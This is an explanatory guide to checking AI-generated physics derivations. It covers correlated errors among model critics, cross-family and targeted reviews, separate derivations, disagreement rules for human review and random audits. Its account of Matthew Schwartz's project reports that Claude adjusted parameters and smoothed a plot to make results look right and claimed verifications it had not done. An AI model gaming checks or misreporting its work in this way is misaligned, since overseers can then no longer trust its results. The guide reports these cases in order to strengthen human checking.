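*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the beta distribution on real models, though for majority votes rather than unanimous acceptance. Each model compared the same two replies several times and picked the better one each time. Treating these judgments as independent gave predictions that were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Using the measured correlation between them reduced the error to less than one point.

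The correlations in that study were far above Han's 0.3. They ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models on one of the datasets and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. They cover all the mistakes the models made when comparing replies, so they may not apply to a critic that reads wrong derivations. Nobody seems to have published the figure for physics. If the correlation there were 0.7, five checks would raise reliability in the running example from 77% to only 85%, and if it were 0.95, to only 78%.

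## Making checks independent and deciding when a person must look

The errors a critic still misses after several readings are mostly ones it is bad at finding, so another reading adds little. A check that works differently can add more. A group can use a different model as the critic, hide the solver's derivation from the critic, give the critic a narrower question, or compare the result with something the solver didn't produce.

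The table is an inference from the evidence in this section and earlier ones, not a measurement:

| Check | Calculation error | Wrong premise | Wrong question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from another model family | Often finds it | Sometimes | Often, if it has the original question | A second strong model and its false alarms |
| Separate derivation from the problem alone | Usually | Only if the second model starts from a different premise | Usually | A full solution, and work to explain any mismatch |
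| Critic that looks for one named error | If someone names it | If someone names it | If someone names it | One run per kind of error |
| Known limit, published result or data | If it changes the value compared | Data can reveal it, but a limit often can't | Sometimes | Finding a valid comparison |

### A critic from another model family

A critic from another developer has partly different training data, so it may not make the same error as the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the solver and critic came from different model families and least when a model checked itself. A critic accepted a solver's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

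Some of this advantage may arise because the solvers a strong critic checked from other families were often weaker than the critic. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers' errors are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, though Alibaba made both. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on specialist knowledge, including graduate-level science, because checking such an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it.

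For a direct comparison, both critics have to read the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed them in fresh contexts with the same prompt:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (43%) |
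| Claude once and GPT once | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval, 7 to 22 points). The reviews in this mixed pair were among the more successful ones, but even the worst mixed pair in the study (45%) did slightly better than the best Claude pair. The mixed pair's gain over two GPT reviews was only four points and not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it differed from Claude.

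The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in its review and GPT found 64. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65.

This experiment can't show how well GPT finds errors that Claude makes naturally, because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions and didn't necessarily believe any of them. The benefit of a second model family could be larger for natural errors. A second family also adds its own false alarms. About 9% of the outside reviewers' unmatched complaints seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

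### Accuracy matters as well as family

A new critic can have less similar errors and still accept many of the same wrong steps. Suppose two critics accept shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the wrong steps, and the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$. The share that both accept is

$$w_{12}=w_1w_2+\rho\sqrt{w_1(1-w_1)\,w_2(1-w_2)}$$

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study 15 open models that judged true and false claims. They read each model's judgment from its hidden states with a simple classifier. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

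If each critic accepts 30% of wrong steps, those correlations give:

| Second critic | Wrong steps that both accept |
|---|---|
| Same family, accepts 30% | 16.6% |
| Different family, accepts 30% | 14.5% |
| Same family, accepts 20% | 12.6% |
| Unrelated errors, accepts 30% | 9.0% |

In this example, a more accurate critic from the same family helps more than an equally accurate one from another family.

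Changing family had an even smaller measured benefit. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a group should test the pair it plans to use.

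The cheapest models may not be worth adding. In Song's experiment, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh context. Models with different names can also share errors. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one a version of the other that could also read images, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

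### A separate derivation

A critic that reads the solver's work may accept its framing and its algebra. To avoid this, a group can give a second model only the problem and its conventions, then compare the two results. Software can evaluate both formulas at several inputs, as Gao and colleagues did when they grouped solutions to physics problems. If the results differ, comparing intermediate quantities can show where the derivations first differ.

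Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different developers that solved each problem without seeing one another's work. The correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model solved the problems repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the reduction came from using a different model, even one from the same family.

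The solver made 12 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The panel chose a correct answer from those attempts on 17 problems, compared with nine when the solver scored its own attempts. This was only partly because some panel members were better at the problems than the solver. In a comparison that matched the models' accuracy, distinct models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher than repeated attempts by one model.

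Agreement meant much less in science than in mathematics:

| Problems | Unanimous answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.9% |

The GPQA result comes from 26 unanimous answers, of which 20 were correct. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was 37%, well below what these models normally score, so the test set-up may have contributed to the errors. But the shared errors are ones physicists should expect. For example, the models gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit, or linked an absorption line to the object astronomers most often associate with it. Deriving the answer separately doesn't prevent such errors when every model makes the same assumption.

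This check requires at least one more full solution, and disagreement doesn't show which solution is wrong. Liu reduced the number of solutions by starting with two models and using all four only if those two disagreed. On MATH-500 this took an average of 2.2 solutions per problem and lost no accuracy. On the harder sets, 60–70% of problems needed all four models, and most research derivations are probably at least as hard.

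### A critic with one specific question

A general request to review a derivation lets the critic decide what to examine. A specific question makes it look for something it might otherwise take for granted. Useful questions for a physics derivation include:

- Where does the solver drop a term, and what shows that the term is small?
- Does each theorem apply in the number of dimensions that the problem specifies?
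- Is the final quantity the one the problem asks for?

Even a general instruction to look for errors can help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of scientific papers containing 145 planted errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

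Peng and colleagues found that the best judge, checking one requirement at a time, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, about the same as the human reference of 94.5%. Checking several requirements in one run was cheaper but less accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format requirements but 86.4% on logic requirements, which are closer to what a physics critic has to judge. A vague question such as "is the physics sensible?" may produce much worse results than these clearly worded requirements.

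The method finds a wrong premise only if someone thinks to ask about it. It can also raise more false alarms, as Park and colleagues found when they asked specifically about omissions. The critic should therefore quote the step and explain what is missing, but it should also be allowed to answer "no problem found".

### A result from outside the derivation

A known limit, a published result or a measurement can contradict a derivation that every model accepts. If two models both treated the swinging rod as a weight on a string, they would get the same wrong period, but timing the swing with a stopwatch would show the error.

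The suspected error has to be one that would change the result of the comparison. The wrong coefficient in the pendulum formula did not affect the small-angle limit, so checking that limit could not reveal it. Published results can also contain errors that the models have learned. Measurements are more independent, but many formal results in theoretical physics have none to compare with.

The solver can also defeat this check if it adjusts the calculation to fit the expected result. Claude did this in a calculation that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised in December 2025. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how it changed parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors. It is safer to hide at least one comparison from the solver until the derivation is finished. If the solver then fails the test and revises its work, the group needs a new comparison,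 because the solver has seen the old one.

### What Schwartz had to check himself

Schwartz's project concerned electron–positron collisions. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles, and standard approximations fail near a kink in its distribution. Claude Opus 4.5 did the calculation in two weeks under Schwartz's supervision. He estimated that it would have taken him three to five months without AI.

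Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found serious problems:

| Problem | What exposed or resolved it |
|---|---|
| The central formula came from a different physical system, and all later results depended on it | Schwartz spent hours confirming the error, then told Claude which part to derive again |
| Claude left out a large source of uncertainty and smoothed a curve to make a plot look better | Schwartz examined how Claude had made the plot |
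| There were bugs in the equations and code | Schwartz told Claude which standard checks to run, and each one revealed some bugs |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some terms | Schwartz went through the calculation himself |

The central formula, a factorization formula, splits the calculation into parts that physicists can compute separately. It contained an error but looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. Once he identified the problem, Claude fixed the formula and redid the calculation.

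The standard checks included taking limits and testing whether the result depended on an arbitrary energy scale. Claude didn't know which checks to make, but once Schwartz named one, it could do it in about five minutes. Schwartz estimated that a student who didn't know how to do the checks might take two weeks for each.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations. He considered agreement among all three models a good sign, but not enough. None of them correctly handled a standard procedure for subtracting infinities, which left an unwanted $\log(4\pi)$. Hsu also used several model families, and they missed a flaw.

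Claude sometimes said it had verified a result when it hadn't. One of its "verification" documents contained coefficients that weren't in the paper. It also tended to return to textbook conventions, even after writing down different ones, and to stop looking after finding one error. Schwartz kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new.

This is one physicist's account, published on Anthropic's website, and he chose a problem where he could check every step. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. His experience still shows that a physicist's time is most valuable when spent on the central formula. Without the hours he spent on it, the paper would have been wrong from the start.

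### When critics disagree

Nobody can read every line that models produce, so a group needs a rule for sending work to a person. One option is to have two critics judge everything and a person review the cases where they disagree. Zhang (July 2026) used such a rule in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a study of three imaginary worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

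Models had to infer each world's rules from observations and use them to make predictions. A Claude judge and a GPT judge separately marked every output. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs for a world, a person reviewed all the disputed cases and gave the final verdicts. Zhang had set this threshold before running the experiment, and all three worlds exceeded it.

For disputes about the physics content in the first audited round of each world, the results were:

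| World | Disputed verdicts | Claude was right | GPT was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force proportional to velocity | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 25 | 22 |

Neither judge could have been relied on to settle their disputes. A group might have decided to trust GPT after the first world, but GPT was wrong in most of the disputes about the next two worlds.

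In Decay World, the solver was not allowed to use words such as "energy" and "friction". The GPT judge sometimes reported a forbidden word that wasn't in the answer, or objected to a word that wasn't on the list. Software can catch the first mistake by searching the answer, but catching the second takes a careful reader.

The solvers often missed their own errors. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model had made an error in an earlier stage, it reported no error when it reviewed its work in a fresh context.

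A 25% disagreement threshold for human review suits a study with many outputs, but it is a poor rule for a single derivation. If two critics disagree on 10 of 50 steps, the rate is 20%, so nobody would review those 10 steps, even though one of them could be the central formula. For a research result, a physicist should look at every disagreement that affects the final answer.

A second critic nearly doubles the number of false alarms to review. If each critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of the other, they will disagree on about 9.5 of 100 correct steps.

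### Errors on which both critics agree

The larger problem is that this rule never sends a shared error to a person. If both of Zhang's judges accepted the same wrong answer, it stayed accepted. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, a second model disagreed with only about 40% of the better model's errors. At that rate, if a critic accepts 20 wrong steps, its partner will miss about 12 of them too.

Asking both critics about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions can find some of these errors with little extra work. For example, the critics can be asked in one session whether a neglected term changes the result by less than 1%, and in another whether it changes the result by 1% or more. If both critics answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer.

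Gorbett and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a consistent misconception, because if both critics accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

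### Random audits of accepted work

To estimate how many shared errors remain, a physicist has to check some of the steps that every critic accepted. The physicist must choose these steps at random, because errors that look suspicious are not typical of those that critics miss.

If a share $p$ of accepted steps is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random steps is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level:

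$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Accepted steps audited, with no errors found | Upper limit on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the physicist finds one error in 300 steps, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the physicist catches every error. If the physicist catches only 80% of them, finding none in 300 steps gives a limit of about 1.25%.

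Auditing 300 steps at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. A group can spread the audits over many derivations, which also gives a better sample because errors within one derivation tend to be related. The group should start a new count when it changes the solver or critics, or moves to a different kind of problem.

If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a 50-step derivation has a 39% chance of containing an error. Random audits are unreliable for catching an error in a single derivation. If one of the 50 steps is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only 20% of the time. A physicist therefore needs to read the steps on which the result depends most, and use the random sample to estimate how often the critics miss errors in the other steps.

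### A procedure for one research derivation

1. **Write down the question before the solver starts.** Include the conventions, the assumptions and the range in which the result should hold. Choose several known results for comparison, and keep at least one from the solver.
2. **Have the solver record each step and what it depends on.** A physicist reads the assumptions and the central formula before the solver builds on them.
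3. **Recompute the algebra with software.** Test the formulas at several ordinary values and in known limits. Mark any step that the software can't handle as "not checked".
4. **Ask a strong model from another developer to derive the result from the problem alone.** Compare the final formulas and the main intermediate results.
5. **Have critics read the derivation in fresh contexts.** Give each run one specific question, including whether an argument is missing and whether the result answers the original question.
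6. **Compare the result with the one kept from the solver.** If they differ, find the cause before changing the derivation.
7. **Have a physicist settle every disagreement that affects the answer.** The physicist also reads all the central steps, any relevant step marked "not checked" and a random sample of the remaining accepted steps.
8. **After any correction, redo the steps that depended on the error and check them again.** Record which check found it and which checks missed it, so that the group can choose better checks for the next derivation.
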